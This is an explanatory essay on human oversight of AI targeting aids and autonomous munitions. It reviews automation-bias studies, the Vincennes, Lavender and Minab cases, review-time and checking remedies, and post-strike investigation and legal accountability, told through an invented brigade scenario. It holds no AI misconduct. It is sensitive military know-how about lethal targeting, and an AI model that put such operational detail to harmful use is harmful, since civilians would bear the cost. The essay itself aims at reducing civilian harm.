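*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how a robot's opinion affects people's decisions to fire a missile. Participants saw a series of eight pictures of places, each marked for 0.65 seconds as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians, listen to the robot's opinion and decide whether to fire. The robot disagreed with them at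 random half of the time. When it did, 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their judgment in 58 percent of cases, and 423 online participants did so in 67 percent. The online group's accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent in those rounds.

Participants could take as long as they liked over the final decision, so haste can't explain this. But they were unsure of what they had seen and couldn't look again. Those who gave in had been less confident from the start.

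A human adviser might sway people as much as a robot does. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months doing command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a written dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After hearing the adviser's recommendation, 49 percent of the cadets who had worked with the robot changed their answer, as did 48 percent of those who had worked with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

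By contrast, the largest study of people already in the armed forces found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real decision support system. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference.

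This is important evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But people who are cautious enough to approve fewer strikes proposed by software might still miss a mistaken target if the software presented it with convincing details. Explanations that increase trust in good recommendations might also increase trust in bad ones.

The experiments used different tasks, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Still, people seem to defer most when they are unsure and can't check for themselves, and least when they can look at the evidence or the likely harm is obvious. The brigade commander at 05:48 hasn't seen the field and is in a worryingly similar position to Holbrook's participants.

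### What a laboratory leaves out

Nobody in these experiments was under fire, had a superior demanding results, or had to approve 200 targets in a week. Such pressure could make people check less, although knowing that real people will die could make them check more.

The advice was also unrealistically bad, because random recommendations are wrong half the time, while a fielded system may be right in 95 cases out of 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Experiments with random advice could therefore understate how easily people accept a rare mistake.

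Their own design also measured only what people do after receiving advice, so it couldn't show whether people overlook a danger because the software gave no warning. In all these studies, participants judged one case at a time, and no study had an officer approve an area in which a weapon would choose its own targets.

### The Vincennes, Gaza and Minab

The best-known real cases didn't involve autonomous weapons either. In one, a warship's officers decided to fire, and the others involved decision support systems. These cases are evidence about the people giving the orders, but not about how well a munition recognises a howitzer.

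When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, its crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgment. The ship's confusing display may explain why. On this account, the crew trusted the system too little. Commanders who teach their staff only to doubt software leave them unprepared for this kind of error.

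In Gaza, the dispute is over how long people spent reviewing targets. Israel's Lavender software gave residents a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine that Responsible Statecraft summarises. A second program warned when a suspect had returned home. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says Lavender produced more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. It also mentions reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

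An article in the legal journal JUSTICE gives the Israeli position that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, and that AI tools haven't changed this principle. It adds that systems such as the Gospel (Habsora) support human judgment rather than replace it. An investigation in the NZ Herald describes intelligence analysts vetting recommendations before a senior officer places them in the target bank. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

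These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule about who decides doesn't determine how long the decision takes. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of review times. Scale matters because reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, but more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

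If Kahn and colleagues are right, the key decision was the acceptable score, which commanders set once and applied to many people. A commander makes a very similar decision when setting the match threshold of an autonomous munition. A lax threshold set in a hurry would affect every later engagement, however carefully the operator watches.

During the 2026 war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base in Minab and killed 175 people, mostly young girls, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on Maven in that campaign, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that the command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Maven. There is therefore good evidence that AI played a part in the campaign.

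O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe Claude's involvement in the school strike as speculation. They also report that Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, thinks Maven targeted the school because of old information, since the site had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. Baker blames the people who failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". His argument is plausible, but it isn't the finding of an investigation.

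If Baker is right, an officer who carefully checked the target against the same database would still have approved it. Only a fresh source could have exposed the mistake. The risk is at least as great with an autonomous munition, which may carry an old no-strike list into an area where nobody will look at the building before the strike.

### People under fire also make mistakes

Machines do not cause all of these problems. Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the twentieth hour of a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos's snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

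Ramos takes this as an argument against autonomous weapons, even though a machine doesn't get tired or frightened. He thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that it should inform the decision rather than make it. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, he writes, but in close ground combat they lack the judgment to tell a child who is hiding from one who is planting a bomb.

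His distinction between open and cluttered places is sound, and it matches the case for keeping munitions away from look-alikes. But human judgment failed in his story despite experienced soldiers, good communications and air support, so the story doesn't by itself show that people judge better than machines. It does show how convincing agreeing reports can be when they come from people who share the same expectation. A person who keeps the decision needs something that can contradict them, such as software or a colleague who hasn't heard the radio.

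### Remedies and what they cost

No single check will catch every mistake. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, used lessons from American operations to recommend a "safety net" of practices, and urged states to judge them by whether they reduce inadvertent engagements. This is also a sensible test for the measures below, though few of them have been tried with commanders using autonomous weapons.

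The most useful decisions are those the commander has already made. At 04:50, the staff could have prepared a second search area around the southern field, with its own exclusion zones, a list of look-alikes and a condition that the photographs be recent. At 05:48, the commander would only have to confirm that the condition still held. Against an incoming missile, almost all decisions have to be made in advance. Preparing them takes staff time, much of it spent on areas nobody will use, and the decisions go out of date.

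A minimum review time prevents the twenty-second approval, but it also lets targets escape. Suppose software reports 100 howitzers, of which 90 are real and 10 are excavators. A two-minute check catches five of the ten mistakes and a five-minute check catches eight. The real guns drive away at unpredictable moments, after ten minutes on average in one case and an hour in the other. If the brigade strikes as soon as each check ends, and hits everything still there, it gets these results:

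| Length of check | Howitzers struck if they stay ten minutes on average | Howitzers struck if they stay an hour on average | Excavators struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Two minutes | 74 | 87 | 5 |
| Five minutes | 55 | 83 | 2 |

In this invented example, if the guns stay in place for an hour, a five-minute check lets seven howitzers escape but spares eight excavators and their drivers. If the guns stay for only ten minutes, 35 escape. On these figures, a commander might reasonably choose a two-minute check for mobile guns and a five-minute check for parked ones. Immediate missile defence needs an exemption. The rule must also give the reviewer a specific task, since a tired officer can easily let the time run out without looking.

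A second checker helps only if they check independently. If two people each miss 30 percent of mistakes, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9 percent. If the second trusts the first, 30 percent still get through. The cadets studied by Tossell and colleagues followed human advice as readily as a robot's, so the second checker should see the photograph before hearing anyone's opinion. Otherwise errors can reinforce one another, as mistaken reports did before a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18. An independent check requires another trained person, whom a small headquarters may not have at six in the morning.

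Requiring a reason for each approval forces the commander to think about the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as giving people time to deliberate before they see the AI's advice, but the experiment they cite in support was about planning healthy meals. Their own results also give reason for doubt, since their participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke and most still gave way when it disagreed.

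A written reason for an attack is more likely to help if it has to contain a fact that didn't come from the software. "05:46 photograph shows three long barrels and no tractors" would meet that requirement, but "System reports artillery" would not. Writing the reason takes perhaps fifteen seconds. Officers may settle on a stock phrase, so someone should read a sample of the reasons each week. Given what happened on the Vincennes, the staff should also have to give a reason for dismissing a warning.

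A cap on attacks per hour leaves time to check each one. If an adequate check takes six minutes and one officer does them all, ten attacks an hour would fill every minute. A cap of six leaves 24 minutes for surprises. The cap has to apply to possible engagements rather than orders, because one order can release a dozen munitions. During a major assault, the seventh target may be the one firing on friendly troops, so the commander needs the authority to lift the cap and a duty to record why.

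Shereshevsky discusses stricter limits on strikes that use decision support. States could presume such a strike unlawful if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow it only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

Smaller operating limits are especially useful when time is short because a commander can set them in one sentence. For example, the commander could allow the munitions to search only within 200 metres of the reported guns instead of across the whole southern district. That circle has one twenty-fifth the area of a circle with a one-kilometre radius, so it would contain about one twenty-fifth as many objects that resemble the guns if they were evenly spread. But a howitzer driving away from the centre at 20 kilometres an hour could leave the circle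 in 36 seconds.

The last remedy is to wait. Delay does little harm when the deadline comes from a plan, but a great deal when shells are landing on people who can't take cover. Waiting gives the staff time to find another means of attack, such as a guided shell, if an observer can keep the guns in sight. Commanders will wait only if their superiors don't treat every missed target as a failure, so the division has to make clear beforehand that a brigade may let enemy guns escape.

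### Questions for a commander with two minutes

A missile defence crew with 20 seconds has no time to go through a list of questions, but a brigade commander does if the staff have rehearsed it and each person knows which questions to answer. The order of the questions matters because early answers may make later questions unnecessary.

1. **Who will be hurt if we wait, and can we protect them some other way?** The officer in touch with the residents may be able to get them off the road.
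2. **Who set this deadline, and can they move it?** If the answer is a plan or a report, take more time.
3. **Do I have the authority to make this change?** Check the target, the area, the weapon's approval and the time.
4. **What do we know that didn't come from the software, and how old is it?** Ask for the time of the photograph.
5. **What else in that area could the weapon strike, and where are the nearest civilians?** "None reported" is not the same as "we looked and found none".
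6. **Does anyone see a reason not to do this?** Ask the most junior person first, before giving an opinion.
7. **How small can we make the area and how short the search?**
8. **What will the weapon do if I say nothing or we lose the link, and who can stop it?**

If nobody can answer the third, fourth, fifth or eighth question, the commander should leave the limits as they are.

At 05:49, the brigade's staff reach the fifth. The residents can shelter behind the embankment, and the officer with them gives the order. The commander may change the area. The latest photograph of the field is two minutes old and shows the howitzers clearly, but a row of trees hides the farmyard beside them, and nobody knows what is in the yard. The commander keeps the old boundary and asks the reconnaissance crew to fly round to the other side. By the time the crew can see into the yard, the howitzers have gone,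 and the brigade will have to find them again before they next fire on the road.

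## After the attack: assessment, investigation and responsibility

By 06:15 all three of the brigade's munitions have struck something. Photographs show wrecked howitzers at two of the impact sites. The third munition lost contact with the crew at 05:36 and kept searching, which the order allowed for ten minutes. At 05:41 an observer saw a flash beside a barn, where photographs now show a burned machine with tracks and a long piece of metal. Nobody on the commander's side saw the machine before the munition hit it.

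The staff first have to work out what the munition hit. After an ordinary strike, they could start by assessing the damage, because they would know what someone had aimed at. They need the answer soon, because the order allows three more munitions only after the intelligence officer has examined the first results. The order's launch authority also ran out at 05:50, so any further attack needs a new approval.

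### What the munition has to record

The picture that made the munition dive would be the most useful evidence, but investigators need more than that to explain a mistake:

- the sensor readings from the first match until impact, with times and positions
- the match score, the threshold, and the versions of the software and target profile
- the objects that the munition examined and rejected
- every command it received, the moment the link failed, and what it did next

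The objects that the munition rejected show whether it is passing over real howitzers. They can also warn the staff of possible mistaken attacks. For example, if an excavator in a gravel pit scored just below the attack threshold, the staff can exclude the pit before another excavator there exceeds it.

When several machines share the work, the record also has to show which sensor found the object, which computer classified it and which weapon fired. As Sari pointed out on EJIL: Talk!, that combination can change with the circumstances, so investigators can't reconstruct it from the equipment list.

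The explosion usually destroys the munition's stored data, so the munition has to transmit its record before impact, and jamming may prevent that. The brigade has no data from its third munition after 05:36. A commander who launches into heavy jamming accepts losing this evidence as well as the abort signal.

Devitt suggests that an autonomous platform's logbook could condense uneventful periods and highlight changes, such as a failed sensor, surprising surroundings or any use of force. That would help a tired officer, but the unit should keep the full record too, because a summary may leave out a detail that nobody expected to matter.

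International rules don't yet require such records. The draft that went to the UN expert group in August 2026 required traceability and explainability, and the ICRC urged states to keep both requirements. According to a UN transcript, the British delegation said "traceable" normally refers to reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic, and thought "explainable" alone would be clearer. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains neither requirement. Armed forces therefore have to demand the records themselves, preferably when they buy the weapon.

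### How a mistake goes unnoticed

Without a record from the munition, the staff have to combine other sources.

| Source | What it can confirm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from before and after | The object's shape and position | A burned excavator can look like a burned gun from above |
| Intercepted enemy messages | The loss of a particular gun | The enemy won't report the loss of a farmer's machine |
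| Fewer shells on the road | The guns have stopped firing | The crews may only have moved |
| Residents, hospitals and aid workers | Who was there and what the machine was for | Witnesses may have died, fled or lost their phones |
| A visit to the site | Nearly everything | It may be impossible for weeks, and someone may have cleared the wreckage |

Staff are most likely to miss a mistake when they start from the label the munition gave the target. An analyst who has already read "howitzer" looks at burned tracks and a long tube, agrees, and counts another howitzer destroyed. The mistaken engagement then becomes evidence that the weapon works well. To avoid this, the analyst should describe the wreck before seeing the label, and "unidentified" should be an acceptable answer.

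When most people have left a district, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an attack harmed no civilians. Staff should also be wary of counting the dead beside a wrecked vehicle as a military crew. Unless someone looks for civilian clothing, tools or the remains of a trailer, the report can easily record a civilian driver as a gunner.

The brigade's analyst records the machine beside the barn as unidentified.

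### What twenty good strikes prove

Suppose the brigade had already made 20 strikes with these munitions before this morning, and the staff had confirmed that every one hit a howitzer. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate of false engagements could still be as high as about 14 percent, so this record does not prove that the weapon is reliable, although many commanders would take it as proof.

If 14 percent of strikes were false, the chance of 20 correct strikes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher rate of false strikes would make such a run even less likely, so statisticians set the upper limit at 14 percent. If one of the 20 strikes is false, the limit rises to about 22 percent.

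| Strikes checked | Upper limit if none was false | Upper limit if one was false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 150 | 2% | 3% |

When the record contains no mistakes, staff in a command post can easily get nearly the same answer by dividing three by the number of strikes.

These figures are upper limits, not best guesses. The true rate may well be 1 percent, and the commander can take account of earlier tests in similar conditions. But the calculation assumes that the staff would have noticed every mistake. If they would notice only half, the upper limit after 20 strikes without a known mistake rises to about 28 percent. If they could identify only 12 of the 20 wrecks, they have 12 good results and eight unknown ones, and the limit is about 22 percent. The calculation also assumes that the strikes were independent, so 20 strikes in the same light against the same model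 of gun are even weaker evidence.

A bigger problem arises when the commander wants to use the record to justify wider limits. The model order confined the munitions to an area with 5 howitzers and 2 look-alikes. If the munitions strike 2 percent of look-alikes, as in the tests, about 1 percent of all strikes there will hit look-alikes. If they strike 6 percent, about 3 percent will. The munitions would make 20 correct strikes in a row about 84 percent of the time at the lower error rate and 59 percent at the higher one, so such a run hardly helps the staff tell which rate applies.

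In the whole district, with 8 howitzers and 40 look-alikes, the same two error rates would make 10 or 25 percent of strikes false. Twenty good strikes in the small area are therefore a poor reason to extend strikes to the rest of the district. The staff would need evidence about the added area, such as a new count of look-alikes or a trial flight without a warhead.

Renewing the existing limits requires less evidence. The commander approved them because the area contained few look-alikes, and can renew them if new photographs show that it still does. A false engagement should count for more than a correct one, though. Even if the munitions' error rate is the same as in testing, there is about a 16 percent chance of at least one false engagement in 20 strikes, so one doesn't prove that the tests were wrong. It is still a good reason to pause and investigate, because the cause might recur.

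### Who can stop the next launch

At 07:10 a resident tells the town's emergency centre that two brothers who drill wells near the barn have not come home. The brigade now has a suspected false engagement. Its first tasks are to send medical help, if anyone can reach the site, and to suspend further use of the munitions.

The commander can suspend the autonomous weapons before knowing whether the strike was lawful. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. Whether a strike was lawful depends on what the commander knew and could have done beforehand, which takes time to establish. If the brigade waited for that answer, it might repeat the mistake several times.

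The authority to stop should be easy to use, and the authority to restart should sit higher up. One workable arrangement would be:

| Who | What they may stop | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, or anyone on the radio net | Munitions in the air | The brigade commander |
| The brigade commander | All launches by the brigade | The division, after a first report |
| The division commander | Launches by every brigade in the division | The division commander, after the investigation |
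| The national authority responsible for the weapon | A software version throughout the force | The same authority, after new tests and any new legal review |

Requiring the division's agreement may make a brigade commander who expects a slow answer hesitate to suspend at all. The division can reduce this risk by promising a first decision within a few hours and by not treating a suspension as an admission of guilt.

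Suspending the munitions, like limiting them tightly, leaves some enemy howitzers in action. The brigade can leave fewer by suspending only the uses that the evidence puts in doubt. It might stop the munitions from searching alone but keep using them when an operator can see the target and approve the strike. It can also still fire guided shells at howitzers that observers have found.

An air-defence battery under missile attack may be unable to stop using its weapon system without exposing the people it protects, so it needs a restricted mode that the crew has rehearsed. The Patriot launchers that commanders put on standby in 2003 show the risk of improvising one.

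### Keeping the evidence and reporting

Routine work can destroy evidence within hours. Control stations overwrite old video, technicians install software updates, and crews fire the remaining munitions from the same batch. Someone should copy the logs, photographs, radio recordings and every version of the order, and set aside at least one unused munition with its software unchanged. The operator, the intelligence officer and the commander should write separate accounts before they discuss the strike, because people's memories of an event tend to converge once they compare them.

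Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches of the law by people under their control. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021), a paper by a US Army lawyer, also cites a 2020 Pentagon directive that requires commanders to investigate alleged violations when there is credible evidence for them.

Both rules are triggered by a possible violation, so a unit that believes it followed the law might conclude that a false engagement is merely bad luck and needs no report. Under Miller's broader rule, if a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of a technical error, the command has to find out why and take reasonable action to prevent a repeat, even if nobody broke the law. This rule is better for autonomous weapons because a fault in one munition may be present in all of them. A brigade can adopt it by ordering its staff to report every suspected false engagement, including those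 that hurt nobody.

The Pentagon's December 2023 instruction on civilian harm, DoDI 3000.17, also covered harm where no violation was suspected. It directed commands to assess reports of harm from their operations, including reports from outside the military, and to decide whether the harm had more likely than not occurred. Staff should check which parts of the instruction their command currently applies.

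The December 2025 draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the CCW GGE on LAWS) would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that might involve violations. On 2 September 2026, according to the UN transcript, Ukraine argued that customary law already imposes a duty to investigate and that this duty doesn't fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how its mechanism would work.

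According to another United Nations transcript, the chair later told states that the adopted report includes measures on responsibility and accountability. But Türkiye stated for the record that it understands each "must" in the text as reflecting only a state's existing obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. National rules and the division's orders still determine who receives the brigade's report and how quickly.

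### Finding the cause

Miller expects the duty to investigate to fall to a high level of command, because a brigade won't have the necessary experts. Another reason to move it upward is that the brigade commander approved the order and shouldn't judge whether it was a good one.

The investigators can load the last photographs of the barn into the same software and see whether the machine matches the target profile. They can change one thing at a time, such as the light, the angle or the position of the long piece of metal. They also have to look beyond the software and the crew, as the Tornado inquiry did.

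Machine learning complicates investigating an attack because even engineers may be unable to say why the software made a particular match. Miller concludes that without "understandable AI", commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or accept that they can't use it lawfully.

The choice may be less stark in practice. Suppose investigators can't explain why the software mistakes a drilling rig for a howitzer when the mast is down, but can show that it does so repeatedly. The commander then knows enough to keep the munitions away from drilling rigs. Miller's warning applies fully when nobody can reproduce the mistake, because then the commander doesn't know what to exclude.

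The quickest correction is usually to tighten the operating limits. The division might require operator approval near farm buildings, or make munitions stop searching as soon as they lose contact. Changing the software takes longer and may require a new review. It also makes earlier results weaker evidence, because 20 good strikes by version 3.2 don't establish how version 3.3 will behave.

A new authorisation should then state what the investigators found, what has changed and what they still don't know. The officer who signs it shouldn't be able to simply reinstate the previous order. It would be sensible to begin with one or two munitions where the fewest objects resemble the target, and to have someone identify each wreck before the next launch.

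### Who answers for the strike

Commanders are directly responsible for their own orders. If a commander knowingly sends a munition to hunt vehicles in a street full of refugees' cars, the munition is only the means of the crime, as a shell would be. Most war crimes involving attacks require a guilty state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that the commander intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or launched one knowing that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. Carelessness is mostly a matter for national military law, which can punish neglect of duty.

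Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. Miller adds that commanders have to seek out reasonably available information, and that the doctrine covers every level of command, including civilian leaders. For example, it would clearly apply to a commander who learned that an operator was deliberately moving search boundaries over villages and did nothing.

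A munition isn't a subordinate under Article 86 of the Protocol, which concerns a breach "committed by a subordinate". It can't commit a crime because it has no intentions or legal duties, and the commander can't punish it. So when a munition strikes the wrong machine, command responsibility applies only if a person under the commander committed a crime.

Operators answer for what they could see and do. In a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group separates the people who exercise control over a system from those in the wider chain of command, and investigators should make the same distinction. Under Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility, people aren't to blame if someone coerced them, if they couldn't have foreseen the outcome, or if circumstances beyond their control left them unable to decide. An operator whose link failed five minutes before the strike meets the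 last condition, but one who watched two men climb onto the machine, had time to abort and did nothing does not.

Developers are usually outside the chain of command and far from the attack. A company that hid a failed test could face prosecution or a lawsuit, but American law often protects contractors who built equipment to the government's specifications. Responsibility may also rest with the officers who passed on the company's figures. Miller writes that a senior commander who gave subordinates an inaccurate assessment of a weapon's reliability might face discipline for failing to train them properly. Junior commanders might still be liable for limitations they should have known about.

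The state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in the conflict. If an attack violates the Protocol, the state may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. Holding the state responsible avoids the problem of proving what one person knew, but it often helps victims little in practice because they seldom have a court where they can bring a claim against a foreign army.

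### When nobody foresaw the strike

Critics argue that autonomous weapons can kill civilians in ways for which nobody is criminally responsible. The commander may have used the weapon as its testers recommended and not expected the strike, the operator may have had no chance to stop it, and the developers may have done competent work. The machine can't be guilty of anything. A soldier who deliberately shot the same people could be put on trial. Miller attributes a version of this argument to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots likewise insists in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

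Miller replies that this is a feature of all military technology, not a loophole. Nobody goes to prison when a well-tested guided bomb fails for the first time and hits a house. Responsibility depends on whether "the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable", a phrase Miller quotes from the US Army lawyer Michael Meier. The commander has to report the first accident and help find its cause. A commander who carries on as before will struggle to argue that a second accident was unforeseeable, and could be criminally liable.

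The comparison with the bomb is fair. It also shows a weakness in the critics' example, because a soldier who honestly mistook a drilling rig for a howitzer wouldn't normally be a war criminal either. The weapon's mistake should be compared with the soldier's, and the law has always left some honest mistakes unpunished.

But Miller's argument depends heavily on the idea that a mistake is unforeseeable only once. The second brigade to use the munition will learn from the first brigade's mistake only if someone noticed, identified and reported it. Software can also make a long series of different mistakes. The munition might strike a drilling rig, then a harvester, then a snowplough, and each commander could say that nothing like it had happened before.

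A commander who knows from the test report that a munition strikes 2 percent of look-alikes can foresee that it will sometimes strike one, though not which one. Most false engagements are therefore foreseeable in general, which weakens the excuse that a particular one could not have been foreseen. It is harder to judge whether the risk was acceptable in the place where the munition was used.

A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. A commander who searched the whole district despite a calculated 55 percent chance of a false engagement might qualify, but courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for criminal liability. In the *Galić* case in 2003, trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

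States could narrow this difference by making it an offence in military law to launch an autonomous weapon without adequate limits on targets, area and time. Miller's model is consistent with this approach, because it holds commanders responsible for the limits, training and investigation that they can provide. Prosecutors would find such an offence easier to prove than a guilty intention, since the written order would show the limits. But the offence could also make commanders too cautious to use a weapon that would have saved lives, or encourage senior officers to have a captain sign the order instead. It should therefore extend to anyone who withheld information about the weapon or pressed for wider limits.

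Crootof's *War Torts* proposes making states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no one has proved that a person was at fault. Victims would receive payment sooner, and the state would have a reason to correct the weapon. But a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost, so they can't replace punishment for people who behave recklessly.

### Two brothers and a drilling rig

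Nine days later the investigators reach the barn. The machine was a tracked drilling rig, and its lowered mast stuck out in front like a gun barrel. It had been under the barn roof when the reconnaissance aircraft took photographs. At 05:38 the two brothers drove it out to save it from the shelling, and both died three minutes later. The munition carried the approved software and stayed inside its limits. The staff had made every check the order required, but no test had included a drilling rig.

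No court is likely to convict anyone for this strike. The commander didn't intend to hit civilians or know that they were there, and no subordinate committed a crime. The order also wasn't obviously reckless. Even at the higher error rate, the staff had calculated only a 12 percent chance of a false engagement, and had weighed that risk against the threat from guns shelling a road full of residents.

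The investigators should still examine the ten-minute search that the order allowed after lost contact. The munition found the rig in the sixth minute. Ending the search when the link failed would have saved the brothers, but it would also have let any jammer defeat the attack. The investigators should also ask why nobody checked what was inside the barns. A reasonable staff might have missed that question at four in the morning, and the next order should then account for it. If an officer raised it and the commander dismissed it, that could be grounds for discipline.

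State responsibility doesn't clearly help the family, because the state may not have broken any rule. The state can offer a payment voluntarily, but it would have to pay only under a system that compensates victims regardless of fault. Such a system suits this case better than any attempt to find a culprit, because the brothers were harmed by a combination of small risks that everyone involved, from the testers to the commander, had accepted.

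Under Miller's model, the family can't get a conviction or compensation, but the army has to act on what happened. The division adds drilling rigs to the list of look-alikes, requires munitions near farm buildings to stop when they lose contact, and sends the findings to every unit that has the same munition. If another brigade ignores the findings and kills a drilling crew in the same way, its commander can't claim that nobody foresaw it.
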